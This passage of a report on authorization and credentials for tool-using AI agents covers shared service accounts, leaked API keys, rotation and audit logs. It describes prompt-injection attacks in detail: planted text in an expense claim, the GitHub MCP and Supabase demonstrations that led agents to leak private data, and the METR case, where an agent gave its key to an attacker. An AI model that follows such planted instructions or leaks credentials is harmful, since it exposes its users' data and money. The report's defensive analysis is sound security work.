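Alice asked a reasonable question, and no attack was involved. If she had opened the finance system herself, it would have shown her only her own claims. The program could have caught the problem at step 4, because it had both her name and the search. Step 5 was a better place to catch it, because the finance system already holds the rules on who may read which claim. But the finance system had no authenticated user to apply those rules to. At step 6 the program didn't check whether Alice was allowed to read the answer, and by then the model already had all eleven claims.

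A correct check would also have left Alice without an answer. If the firm is willing to let staff know typical prices, it can build a tool that returns only averages, so the model never receives Bob's claim.

### Carl writes an instruction into his claim

Dana, a manager, is allowed to approve claims of up to £1,000 from her own team. She asks the approvals agent which claims are waiting for her. One is from Carl, who is claiming £4,800 and has written text in the description field that looks to a model like an instruction to approve the claim.

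The first round of steps works as intended, and the finance system returns the waiting claims. At step 6, the program passes them to the model together with Dana's question, and nothing separates Carl's description from her instructions. Back at step 3, the model returns a second tool call, this time to approve Carl's claim. At step 4, the program attaches the key without checking whether Dana's request for a list calls for an approval. At step 5, the finance system approves the payment because the service account is allowed to approve payments. It can't apply Dana's £1,000 limit because nothing in the request links it to Dana.

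Carl has permission to submit claims but not to approve them. He never logged in to the approvals agent or had the key, but he used the account's authority by writing in a field that every employee may fill in. The agent may read the claim but should not follow instructions in it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection in general as borrowed authority of this kind. They argue that an attack's severity depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment, not on how sophisticated the text is.

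The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view in December 2025. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" because the model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the centre's warning that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated in the same way.

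The Record adds that the traditional fixes for a confused deputy don't apply to language models. That seems right for fixes that rely on the deputy's judgement. Tymshare's programmers knew which line of code wrote the statistics and which wrote the debugging notes, so they could pick an authority for each. An agent's model produces every tool call from one mixed body of text. If the model had to pick the authority, Carl's description could influence the choice. Hardy's other remedy, limiting what the deputy receives, doesn't depend on its judgement and still works for an agent.

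### GitHub, May 2025

GitHub stores software projects in public or private repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change them through a user's account. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), by Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, shows what can go wrong, using a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones.

Anyone on GitHub can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers opened an issue containing a prompt injection on the game's public repository. Acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus in Anthropic's desktop program, to look at the open issues. The agent read the injection, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The material included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South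 America and the owner's salary. The desktop program asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs point out that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

*Attack via GitHub MCP server* (heise online) reports that the demonstration used no bug in the server, and that the agent could read the private data because it worked through the user's account. That account belonged to one person, so it wasn't a shared service account. The attack crossed the boundary between the account's owner and a stranger who could write on a public page.

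GitHub has since added several protections. In December, GitHub (2025) introduced a lockdown mode for public repositories, which withholds an issue if its author doesn't have permission to change the code. This would have kept the stranger's issue from the agent. But project owners let strangers open issues because they want their bug reports, and an agent in lockdown mode can't help with those. The server also began to remove hidden text from issues and pull requests by default, but this doesn't stop instructions written in visible text.

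### Supabase, summer 2025

Supabase hosts databases and offers row-level security, in which the database checks whether the user may read or change each row. Alice's search did not go through this check. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that the security company General Analysis devised against Supabase's MCP server.

In the scenario, a software company keeps customers' support tickets in one table and secret access tokens in another. A developer asks a coding agent to list the latest tickets. The agent connects through a role called "service_role", which row-level security does not restrict. One customer's ticket contains a prompt injection, and the agent follows it, reads the token table and adds the contents to the ticket as a new message. The customer, who has no access to the token table, then reads the tokens in the support thread.

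Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) replies that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP, and that MCP does not bypass row-level security, which remains fully enforced. Supabase then concedes that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The ​claim about row-level security and the concession are both accurate, because the database enforced its rules on every role they cover, but they don't cover the agent's role. Similarly, in Alice's search, the finance system checked the service account properly.

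Willison points out that Supabase's documentation already recommended a read-only mode, in which the agent could not have written the tokens into the ticket. Supabase still calls prompt injection the main concern in that mode, because the agent can read private rows and may have another way to pass them on. Its firmest advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. That advice is sound for a developer testing an application, but it does not help the expenses agent, which has to answer questions about real claims.

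### What the usual defences miss

A firm that wants to keep its shared account has three common defences, and they behave differently in Alice's case and Carl's.

| Defence | Runs outside the model? | Alice's hotel question | Carl's £4,800 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model whose data it may show | No | May work | May work |
| Scanning the output for forbidden content | Yes, if fixed code does it | Catches names more easily than facts | No effect on the approval |
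| Checking permissions in the agent's code | Yes | Works for every tool that has the check | Works if the code knows Dana's limit |

The easiest fix is for the firm to add a rule to the agent's standing instructions that it must show people only their own claims. The model will probably follow the rule when somebody asks outright for Bob's claims, but it may not apply it to a question about hotel prices, which doesn't look like a request for anyone's data. Carl's text is harder still to guard against because the model reads it alongside the rule and may follow it instead. Supabase tried wrapping database results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and experimented with a second model that looked for dangerous content. It reports that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

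Models have improved since then, and Surapani and colleagues accept that training a model to rank its instructions makes it follow planted text less often. But unlike the accidents in PocketOS's case, an attack can be repeated on purpose. If a model follows such text one time in fifty, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries fifty times has about a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Carl might arouse suspicion long before his fiftieth claim, but a stranger on a public website can keep opening new accounts to try again.

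Prompts can't override the rules of a filter written in ordinary code, but the filter can only block what it can recognise. In August, GitHub (2025) began to scan the inputs of its server's tool calls in public repositories and to block any that contain an exposed secret, such as a key. The salary and the plan to move abroad that leaked in the Pacman demonstration don't look like keys. A filter on Alice's answer could remove Bob's name but leave a sentence about a colleague with a hospital appointment in March, which might be enough for anyone in his team to identify him. A filter on answers also can't stop Carl's approval, because the agent sends it as a tool call before writing an answer.

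The strongest of the three is a check in the agent's own code. The program knows that Alice has logged in, so it can put her name in the search regardless of what the model wrote. Such checks are hard to keep complete. The code can fill in the employee field of a claims search, but a tool that accepts any database query may have no such field. The firm would also have to copy the finance system's rules on managers, limits and holiday cover into three agents, and update every copy when somebody changes jobs. Tymshare arrived at its fourteen conditions this way. A program that uses the shared key without going through this code also avoids the check.

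The check can also run with the wrong user's credentials. NVD's *CVE-2026-48529 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how this happened in GitHub's lockdown mode. When one copy of the server handled several users, it kept the first user's connection and ran everyone else's lockdown queries with that user's credentials. GitHub fixed this in version 1.1.2, and the entry mentions no attack that used the flaw. Aikido (2026), a security vendor, lists an earlier fault in which the same mode could misjudge who had permission to change a repository. Lockdown mode's protection against strangers' text depends on identifying users and their permissions correctly, which the code failed to do in both cases.

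Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off in where a firm puts its checks. A check close to the model can take the task into account but is easier to bypass, while one at the finance system is hard to bypass but can usually use only the credential. According to Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025), firms shouldn't rely on the model alone to enforce security boundaries and should use external safeguards to limit the damage from a successful injection.

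### What changes when the agent has Dana's own credential

Suppose the firm replaces the shared account with a separate credential for each agent, limited to what that agent's user may do. Alice's search now returns only her own claims, so the model cannot summarise Bob's. When the approvals agent tries to approve Carl's £4,800, the finance system applies Dana's limit and refuses.

Carl's next claim is for £900, an amount Dana may approve. The agent has her credential, so the finance system accepts the approval. The system now checks the right person's permissions, but it still can't detect that the idea came from Carl. The firm can narrow the credential further, so that a request for a list lets the agent only read, and then the approval fails at any amount. Even so, Carl's text might lead the agent to tell Dana that somebody has already checked his receipts, and she might approve the claim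 herself.

The Pacman demonstration is an example of this situation. The account's owner was allowed to read the private repositories and write to the public one, so limiting the agent to its user's permissions would not have prevented the leak. Restricting the token to the Pacman repository would have stopped it. GitHub (2026) announced in January that its server now also hides tools that don't match the token's permissions, but this doesn't reduce the token's permissions. Even very tight permissions can leave gaps. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows that an agent allowed to post in only one private Slack channel could still leak data outside the organisation, because posting a link there triggers a request to the linked site.

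Some defences therefore check the sequence of actions as well as the permission for each. Invariant Labs, which sells such tools, proposes a rule that blocks an agent from touching a second repository in the same session. The rule would have stopped the Pacman leak, even though the token allowed both steps, but it can't prevent harm within a single repository. A research design called CaMeL, which Supabase recommends to firms that run their own models, goes further. It works out the plan from the user's request before any outside text can affect it. Dana's request for a list would produce a plan with one read action and no approval action, and Carl's description couldn't add a step.

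This protection makes the agent somewhat less flexible, as Surapani and colleagues note of such designs in general. If Dana asked the agent to deal with whatever was waiting, she would have to specify beforehand what it could approve. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC's advice that if the remaining risk is too high, the system may not be a good use for a language model. The firm could accept the risk of letting the agent list claims and leave approvals to Dana.

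## Keys that leak and stay valid

Carl could use the finance key only through the approvals agent, but anyone with a copy of it can send requests to the finance system from their own computer for as long as the key works.

The harm from a leak therefore depends partly on exposure time, the period between when a copy of the key gets out and when the issuing service stops accepting it. For a permanent key that nobody replaces, exposure time has no limit.

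### From creation to revocation

The key at the 200-person firm might go through these steps.

1. An administrator creates the service account in January, and the finance system gives her a key with no end date.
2. She sends the key to a developer in a chat message. He saves it in a configuration file on his laptop. He also puts it in an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts, on each of the three servers that run the agents. The firm now has five copies.
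3. The expenses agent's program reads the key so that it can attach it to requests. If the agent has a tool for opening files, its model can read the key too.
4. A request fails one day, and the model opens the configuration file to find out why. The key is now in the text that the program sends to the model and in the log of the conversation. A month later, the developer publishes some of the project's code on GitHub and forgets that the configuration file is in the same folder.
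5. An outsider who is searching public code finds the key.
6. The outsider uses it to read claims or approve payments. The finance system's log shows the service account's name, as it does every day.
7. Somebody at the firm notices a strange payment, or a company that scans public code sends a warning.
8. The administrator revokes the key and issues a new one, which also interrupts all three agents.

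Most of these steps are older than agents. Agents add a new reader at step 3, since an ordinary program only handles the key in the fixed way its code specifies. They also add prompts and conversation logs to the many places where a copy could already end up at step 4. Microsoft's announcement of a product that searches for leaked credentials lists email threads, chat messages, Word documents and screenshots of logs.

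Microsoft (2026) found a real example of step 3 in Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent inside GitHub's automated workflows. Anthropic had hidden the environment variables from commands the agent ran, but not from its file-reading tool, so an agent processing comments from strangers could read its own Anthropic API key. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.128.

Attackers' agents speed up steps 5 and 6. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* describes a test by GitGuardian, which sells software that detects leaked secrets (keys, passwords and tokens). The article is sponsored and was written by a GitGuardian employee. GitGuardian planted nine secrets in a simulated GitHub project and gave an agent access to it. In every run where the agent investigated the project, it began looking for secrets within 6 to 13 seconds and found eight of the nine, even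 when prompted only to do a general security assessment. The agent refused to use the secrets it found.

One of those eight was a key that, according to the project's history, a developer deleted in the next commit (saved set of changes). Git keeps every earlier version of a project, so a key deleted from the current files remains in the history, and it still works. Only revoking the key at step 8 ends the exposure. Steps 7 and 8 usually still depend on people.

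### Counting the leaks on GitHub

The most widely quoted figures on leaked keys come from GitGuardian's annual report, *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), though the company has an obvious commercial interest in the problem. GitGuardian found 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34 per cent more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81 per cent.

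The overall rise mostly reflects the growth of GitHub. Public commits increased by 43 per cent in 2025, according to GitGuardian's press release (2026), so secrets per commit fell by about 6 per cent. Active developers increased by 33 per cent, which leaves secrets per developer almost unchanged. The press release claims that leaked secrets are growing faster than the software ecosystem, based on a comparison with the number of developers since 2021, but this isn't true of commits in 2025. Secrets for AI services did grow faster than commits, perhaps simply because many more projects now use those services.

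GitGuardian also found that 3.2 per cent of commits developers made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked a secret, compared with 1.5 per cent of all public commits. The headline of SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026) refers to coding assistants in general, but the 3.2 per cent figure covers only Claude Code.

The higher rate doesn't prove that Claude Code causes leaks. People may use it more often for new projects that need keys for many outside services. Their commits may be longer, with more lines in which a key could appear. Some may be beginners, since 54 per cent of GitHub's active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year. GitGuardian warns against blaming the gap simply on the tool, because developers remain in control. A fairer test would compare similar commits by the same developers with and without the agent.

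Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in configuration files for MCP, the standard that connects agents to tools. About 14 per cent were connection strings for PostgreSQL databases, which usually contain a password. Developers copy sample configurations from one another, so when a sample has a key written into the file, other developers learn to do the same.

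In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. More than 64 per cent still worked, so the owners of most of these secrets had left them active for more than three years. The summary of GitGuardian's report describes this as 64 per cent of secrets "leaked in 2022", which could be read as including secrets that were already invalid when GitGuardian first checked them. The report also cautions that a valid secret isn't always dangerous, since some give access to nothing of value.

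### METR, March 2026

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an attacker had stolen one of its API keys in March. One of its researchers had been running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon and had built a web page to manage them. The server held a key to METR's general account with a model developer. That account gave access only to public models, and the researcher had no access to METR's sensitive data.

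The researcher meant the page to be on the internet, but behind a Google login. A model had written the page's code from plain-language requests, and a fault in the code switched off the login without warning. For several days, anyone who found the page could use the agents.

METR suspects that the attacker was looking through newly registered websites for this kind of mistake. The attacker asked an agent for its model provider's API key, and the agent gave it. The attacker also added an SSH key, a credential for logging in to a server remotely, to keep access. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the stolen credentials to run through about $600,000 worth of credits. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so nobody had to pay that amount, although ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* calls it a bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal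 METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* describes the sum as the credits' commercial value rather than a direct loss.

METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its staff routinely run very large tests and were used to strange, often meaningless error messages about exceeding usage limits. Not every user could see on the internal usage page which requests the developer had rejected for exceeding those limits. Because the credits were free, no budget ran out, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on such a key. A firm that pays for its model calls might have noticed within days, when the charges appeared.

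Once staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any test, they traced it to the server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, shut the server down, replaced every credential on it and wiped the researcher's laptop. METR and an outside security firm found no sign that the attacker had got further than the one key. METR has since shortened the lives of its credentials, tightened its rules on keeping them on machines it doesn't own, added spending alerts to keys where it can, and begun reviewing applications before researchers make them public.

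The last of those changes would have shortened the three weeks. If the agent had held a token that expired after 15 minutes, the stolen copy would have worked for about one two-thousandth as long, and the attacker, at the same average rate, would have used about $300 of credits.

That comparison overstates the token's benefit, because the attacker could also log in to the server. If the server could get new tokens for its agents, the attacker might have collected one every 15 minutes for the same three weeks. The attacker might also have asked the agent again while the page was still open. But the attacker would have needed that server to keep getting short-lived tokens, so shutting it down would have ended the theft within 15 minutes. The permanent key worked from any computer, and METR had to replace it as well. A spending limit, if one had been available, would have capped the loss with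 either kind of credential.

### Old Google keys that gained access to Gemini

METR's key at least didn't become more powerful between the day METR received it and the day it was stolen, but some keys do. Leon describes keys that became more powerful years after developers had published them, in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. He works for Truffle Security, which makes a tool for finding leaked secrets.

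For more than a decade, Google told developers that the keys for services such as Google Maps were not secret. Developers put the keys in web pages, where any visitor could read them, and Google used them to identify which customer's project to bill. Then Google launched an API for Gemini, its family of AI models. When someone enabled that API in an existing project, the project's old unrestricted keys began to work for Gemini too, and Google did not notify the owner. New keys were unrestricted by default. Anyone who copied such a key from a web page could now read files that the customer had uploaded to Gemini and run up charges on the customer's account.

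Leon's team searched an archive of web pages from November 2025 and found 2,863 live keys with this problem. Some belonged to large financial institutions and security companies. One came from the public website of a Google product and had been there since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The team confirmed that the key worked by using it to request the Gemini API's list of models.

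Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025, and four days later Google replied that the keys were behaving as intended. Google reclassified the problem as a bug on 2 December, after seeing examples from its own websites. A spokesperson told The Hacker News that the company had begun to detect and block attempts to access Gemini with leaked keys. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini has rejected unrestricted keys since 19 June 2026, and Google planned to end support for the old type of key by September.

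The cost to customers is harder to establish. One Reddit user claimed that a stolen Google key had run up $82,314 in charges in two days, on an account that normally cost $180 a month. The Hacker News said nobody knew whether attackers had exploited this flaw. Truffle Security later presented those charges, and others its readers reported, as real consequences of the flaw. The bills may well be genuine, but the flaw may not have caused them, because a stolen key can run up charges even if it gained no permissions after it was created.

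The finding doesn't depend on the bills. A key's permissions can grow after an administrator checks them at creation. If the maker of the firm's finance system added a payroll service and opened it to existing accounts, every copy of the January key would also give access to payroll, including the copy on GitHub. A new short-lived token might also carry the extra permission, but one that leaked in January would have expired months earlier.

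### Five minutes from search to data

On 5 November 2026, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used ARTEX, a freely available framework in which AI agents carry out security tests. Their agents searched GitHub for leaked credentials and used them to get into the organisations that owned them. In one case, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026), an agent went from searching GitHub to stealing data in five minutes. The data came from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's service for storing secrets, so one leaked credential may have exposed many others. The sponsored article by GitGuardian's employee adds that some of the agent's requests failed for a technical reason, but its corrected requests succeeded about 28 seconds later.

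Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that five minutes is the time in one observed case, not an average. That time is counted from when the agent began to search, so the credential could already have been public for an hour or for years. The press disagrees about the tool. GitGuardian's employee attributes the case to ARTEX, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* notes that Microsoft credits agentic software in general. The disagreement doesn't affect the timing, but it means the case isn't a reliable measure of ARTEX.

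Other recent intrusions took from minutes to hours. Google's researchers saw attackers go from a compromised account to deep access in 15 minutes. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports an intrusion that took just under three hours, although the attackers guessed passwords rather than starting from a leaked key. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who explored a victim's cloud account for about fifteen and a half hours. The main burst of destruction then took about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete storage accounts. One of the victim's application secrets had appeared in a public GitHub post, but Microsoft could not confirm that the attacker got in that way.

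These times show how quickly a defender may have to respond, but not how much faster agents are than skilled people with good scripts, because no one has run the same attacks by hand for comparison. Help Net Security also quotes the NCSC, which finds that such tools "trade stealth for speed" and send so much traffic that they are easier to spot. That helps if monitoring software can cut off the account automatically, but a person who doesn't read the alert right away will be too late to stop a five-minute theft. A valid key may not trigger an alert at all, because the request looks like the application's normal work.

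Attackers may also use stolen keys to carry out further attacks. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, a second-hand account of Amazon's findings, mentions a campaign in which thieves used stolen access to AI models to run agents that searched for more keys. If that is right, even a key like METR's, which only gives access to public models, is worth stealing.

### Whether API keys are to blame

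OAuth is a standard that lets one application obtain tokens for another service without asking users for their passwords. Replacing API keys with OAuth can help a good deal, but the Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025 shows that changing the credential's format isn't enough.

Salesloft owned Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their sales websites. Many of those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for the connections. Attackers stole the tokens, which let them in without a Salesforce password or an API key, and spent about ten days copying data from hundreds of companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for more credentials. The thefts through Drift stopped when Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens.

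Like the firm's finance key, the stolen tokens were bearer credentials, and they kept working for days after the theft. An OAuth access token often expires within hours, but a background application usually also has a refresh token, which can last for months and which it exchanges for new access tokens. Drift made the consequences worse by holding credentials for so many customers in one place.

The credentials in Microsoft's November report were also part of OAuth. They were application secrets, which a program uses to prove its identity when it requests a token. A token may expire in an hour, but that gives little protection because anyone with a copy of the secret can request another. In the destructive attack that Biometric Update describes, Microsoft counted five tokens that its systems had issued to the identity behind the deletions.

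A permanent OAuth secret in a configuration file is as dangerous as a permanent API key with the same permissions. API keys are often dangerous because a copy works for a long time and the service asks for no other proof, but any credential can have these properties. The firm therefore needs to find out how long a copy of each credential, or anything the holder can exchange it for, will work, and whether the service requires further proof.

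### Why rotation on a schedule helps less

Replacing a key at regular intervals, which security staff call rotation, is the traditional way to limit exposure time. Let T be the time between replacements and s the time from the leak to the thief's first use of the key. If the key leaks at a random moment in its life, its remaining life is equally likely to be anything from zero to T. The chance that it stops working before the thief first uses it is then

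s / T, or 1 if s is longer than T.

| Time from leak to first use (s) | Key replaced every 90 days | Key replaced daily | Token that lasts 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 day | 1.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 0.05% | 4.2% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 0.004% | 0.35% | 33% |

If a thief takes a month to use a leaked key, rotating keys every 90 days prevents the first use one time in three. If the thief takes only five minutes, the chance falls to about one in 26,000, and the firm would need credentials that last 15 minutes to get back to one in three. The five-minute row is hypothetical, since the five minutes in Microsoft's case ran from the start of the search and not from the leak. These figures assume that the key leaks at a random moment in its life, which probably overstates the benefit of rotation, because developers tend to paste a key into a file soon after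 they create it, when it is still valid for almost the full 90 days.

Rotation still limits how long a stolen key works. If keys are replaced every 90 days, a stolen one works for another 45 days on average and never more than 90. If the owners of the secrets that GitGuardian retested had rotated them every 90 days, none of the 2022 secrets would still have worked in 2026. In METR's case, a 90-day schedule would have had a 23 per cent chance of replacing the key during the three weeks. But the new key would have gone to the same server, where the attacker could log in and might have taken it too.

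Help Net Security's article on the 29 million secrets recommends replacing a key in response to events, such as a change in its permissions or unusual use, instead of on a fixed schedule. A warning that the key has appeared in public code is an even clearer reason to replace it. GitHub scans public projects for secrets and alerts the owner, and Google now automatically blocks leaked keys from accessing Gemini. Of these measures, only automatic blocking could act before a thief who needs just minutes. A firm that puts each warning in a ticket queue and changes its production systems once a week will almost always be too late. But it has reason to be careful, because revoking a key without knowing which programs use it can cause an outage.

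Companies don't always revoke stolen credentials, even when the theft is publicly known. In May 2026, an attacker used credentials stolen from Microsoft's GitHub projects to publish malicious software packages, which the package service soon removed. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) cites two groups of outside researchers who say Microsoft never replaced those credentials. About a month later, the same attacker apparently used them again and compromised 73 more projects.

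## What a shared account removes from the audit trail

Suppose the firm still uses the shared account and has paid Carl's £4,800 claim. A week later, an accountant notices that the amount is far above any team manager's approval limit and asks the security officer to investigate. The officer needs to know which user made the request, which agent acted, under what permission, what the agent did, and whether the firm's rules allowed it.

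The finance system has one line about the approval:

`2026-04-14T10:42:07Z account=svc-finance action=payment.approve claim=20417 amount=4800.00 result=allowed`

| Question | What the line contains | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Which user asked? | Nothing | No |
| Which agent acted? | An account that three agents use | No |
| Under what permission? | The account's permission to approve payments | Only for the account |
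| What did the agent do? | Approved claim 20417 for £4,800 | Yes |
| Did the firm's rules allow it? | "allowed" | Only for the account |

The word "allowed" is accurate but misleading, because it refers to the account's permissions and not to Dana's £1,000 limit. An auditor looking for refused requests will find nothing wrong that morning. Surapani and colleagues consider a request like this more dangerous than one with no credential, because it passes every formal check but can't be traced to anyone. The finance system would have refused a request without a credential.

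### From 600 candidates to 12

If any of the 200 employees can use any of the three agents, the log line could have come from any of 200 × 3 = 600 pairs of user and agent. That count assumes nobody outside the firm has a copy of the key.

The officer can use other records to narrow down the candidate sessions. The agents' program might log when each session, meaning one user's conversation with one agent, begins and ends. If 12 sessions were open at 10:42, there are 12 candidates. Without further evidence, each has a one in twelve chance of being the right one, which isn't enough to accuse anybody. If only the approvals agent had a tool for approving payments that day, and three of the 12 sessions were with that agent, three candidates remain. A network address in the log would also identify the agent if each agent had its own server, but not if they shared one.

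Repeated incidents are much easier to trace than a single payment, because the officer can compare the lists of user-agent pairs that had sessions open. Suppose the same user and agent cause a second wrong payment on another day, again with 12 sessions open. The right pair is on both lists. Each of the other 599 pairs has an 11 in 599 chance of being on a given list, so the expected number of other pairs on both is 599 × (11/599)², or about 0.2. In practice it will be higher, because people who use an agent all day turn up on every list.

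### Joining the agents' log to the finance system's

The officer can do better by finding the particular tool call in the agents' own log. This works best if the program and the finance system both record a request number.

1. Dana opens a session, and the program stores its number with her name and the agent's.
2. The model returns a tool call. The program creates a random request number and writes it in its log with the session number, the tool and the inputs.
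3. The program sends the request number to the finance system along with the request.
4. The finance system copies the number into its own log line.
5. The officer looks the number up in the agents' log and finds Dana's session with the approvals agent.

The line above has no request number, so the officer has to match it to a request by time. If the two systems' clocks differ by up to w seconds, the officer must consider every similar request within w seconds of the line's timestamp. If similar requests pass through the account at random, at an average of r per second, the chance that no other similar request falls in that window is e^(−2wr).

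| Type of request | Requests per hour | Clocks within 5 seconds | Clocks within half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for claims | 600 | 19% | 85% |
| Approve a payment | 6 | 98% | 99.8% |

The rates are illustrative, but they show that matching log entries by time works well for rare actions and poorly for common ones. The officer can probably trace the £4,800 approval this way, but finding out who read Bob's hotel claim could be much harder. Matching inputs helps when both logs record them, since few sessions will search for the same employee within the same ten seconds.

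Ordinary events can spoil the match even when the clocks agree. If the finance system's reply gets lost, the program may resend the request, so one tool call produces two lines. If the program logs only the final attempt, the other line has no match. Background tasks can also run when no session is open. If Dana asks the agent on Friday to process routine claims every night, an approval at 2 a.m. on Tuesday belongs to no open session, and the officer has to find the record of who set up the task.

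An agent may also hand part of its work to a sub-agent. The sub-agent's log may name only the first agent as the requester, so the officer also needs the first agent's log and the session log behind it. Surapani and colleagues point out that every step in such a chain can have a valid identity while the connection to the original request is lost, because an agent in the middle may shorten or drop the task description. The firm must also keep its agents' logs for as long as its financial records. If it keeps financial records for years but deletes the logs after 30 days, it can no longer trace older records to the original requests.

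Existing products supply only some of what the officer needs. AWS's documentation for its MCP Server, which connects agents to AWS cloud services, shows log entries with both a session number and a request number. But the log files don't list events in any specific order, and their tool names may differ slightly from those the agent's own software uses. Google's log format has a request number that one system can pass to the next, but Google Cloud's *AuditLog* specifies only a low chance of duplicates within a single day for one service. Searching a year of logs by that number alone could therefore return the wrong request.

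### What AWS and Google record about the original caller

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* says that audit logs help answer the question "Who did what, where, and when?" Someone investigating an agent's actions also needs to know whom the agent was acting for. Google's and AWS's logs both have fields for that, but whether those fields are filled in depends on how a firm sets up its agents' access.

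Every entry in CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, describes the caller, and AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* gives examples. If three agents share one account's permanent key, the entry can include the account's name and the key's identifier, but nothing in it identifies Alice or Dana. The usual alternative is a role, a set of permissions that a program takes on for a limited session. The entry then contains the role and a name for the session.

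Tracing a role's actions back to a person used to be laborious. An investigator had to find the event that started the session by matching its key identifier, and AWS describes customers building several small programs and a database to compare those identifiers across logs. Administrators can now require a "source identity", a short piece of text such as a user name, at the start of a session, and CloudTrail includes it in the entries for later actions. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change the value during the session, even if the program takes a second role.

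That permanence is useful to an investigator, but it can lead to false records at a firm whose agents serve many people. If the program opens one session in the morning and uses it for everybody, CloudTrail will attribute all the requests to the first name the program gave, so the program needs a separate session for each user. The firm also has to make sure that the program supplies the right name, because AWS doesn't control the value. CloudTrail does not capture the source identity when one of AWS's own services acts for an employee, though a separate feature covers some of those cases. AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026) explains that, for one machine-learning service, the log includes the specific user as well as the role when this feature is on.

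Google Cloud's *Example logs for service accounts* shows that a request made with a service account's key produces a log entry with the account's address and the key's name. A firm that can't yet give up its shared account could at least give each agent its own key. The entry would then identify the agent, leaving 200 candidates instead of 600, although the account's permissions would stay just as broad.

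Google also lets a person or program create a short-lived credential for a service account. The log of a request made with that credential generally identifies both the account and whoever created the credential. The officer will see Dana's name if she created it, but if the agents' server creates credentials for everyone, the officer will see only the server's identity, which is hardly more useful than the account's. Google logs the creation itself only if the customer has turned on an optional type of log, which may cost extra, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*.

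The Google Cloud format has a field for the end user who started a chain of calls between Google's own services. It also has a "callerAgent" field for information about a caller that is an agent. The published definition of that field's contents reads "This type has no fields", so Google has reserved a place for the agent's identity but hasn't yet specified what goes in it.

### When the agent uses Dana's own login

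A firm can get a person's name into every log line by letting the agent log in as its user. If the approvals agent is using Dana's login when it follows instructions in the text of Carl's £900 claim, the finance system records that Dana approved the payment.

Dana did not choose that approval, but the log looks the same as if she had. Oswal and Cadeddu describe the two cases as indistinguishable in every later log. Under the shared account, the officer at least knew that a name was missing. Now the record looks complete, so the officer may not think to check the agents' log. The Slack message that Claude Opus 4.6 posted from an employee's account left the same kind of misleading record.

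Both shortcuts weaken non-repudiation, the security property that prevents people from credibly denying acts they performed or authorised. When the agent uses Dana's login, she can't use the finance log to show that she never approved Carl's claim. She could also approve a friend's false claim by hand and blame the agent, and the log couldn't be used to disprove it. Under the shared account, each of the 12 people with an open session can say that one of the other 11 was responsible. Fisher and Galluzzo consider such gaps especially serious in financial transactions and in the sharing of health information, where non-repudiation is a core requirement.

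Better credentials can only partly restore that proof. Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that the holder of a key signed a request, which cryptography provides reliably, from proof that a person understood and intended the result, which they call an open problem. Dana approves a goal in ordinary language and a model turns it into particular tool calls, so she never signs the payment to Carl. The firm could ask her to confirm each payment separately, which would be good evidence if she read what she confirmed, but if she gives forty confirmations a day, they are weak evidence of what she meant to approve.

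An investigator may still find clues that an agent made the requests. For example, Dana could not have typed forty requests in one second. The name of the client software can also help, but Google Cloud cautions that the caller supplies this name and nobody has authenticated it.

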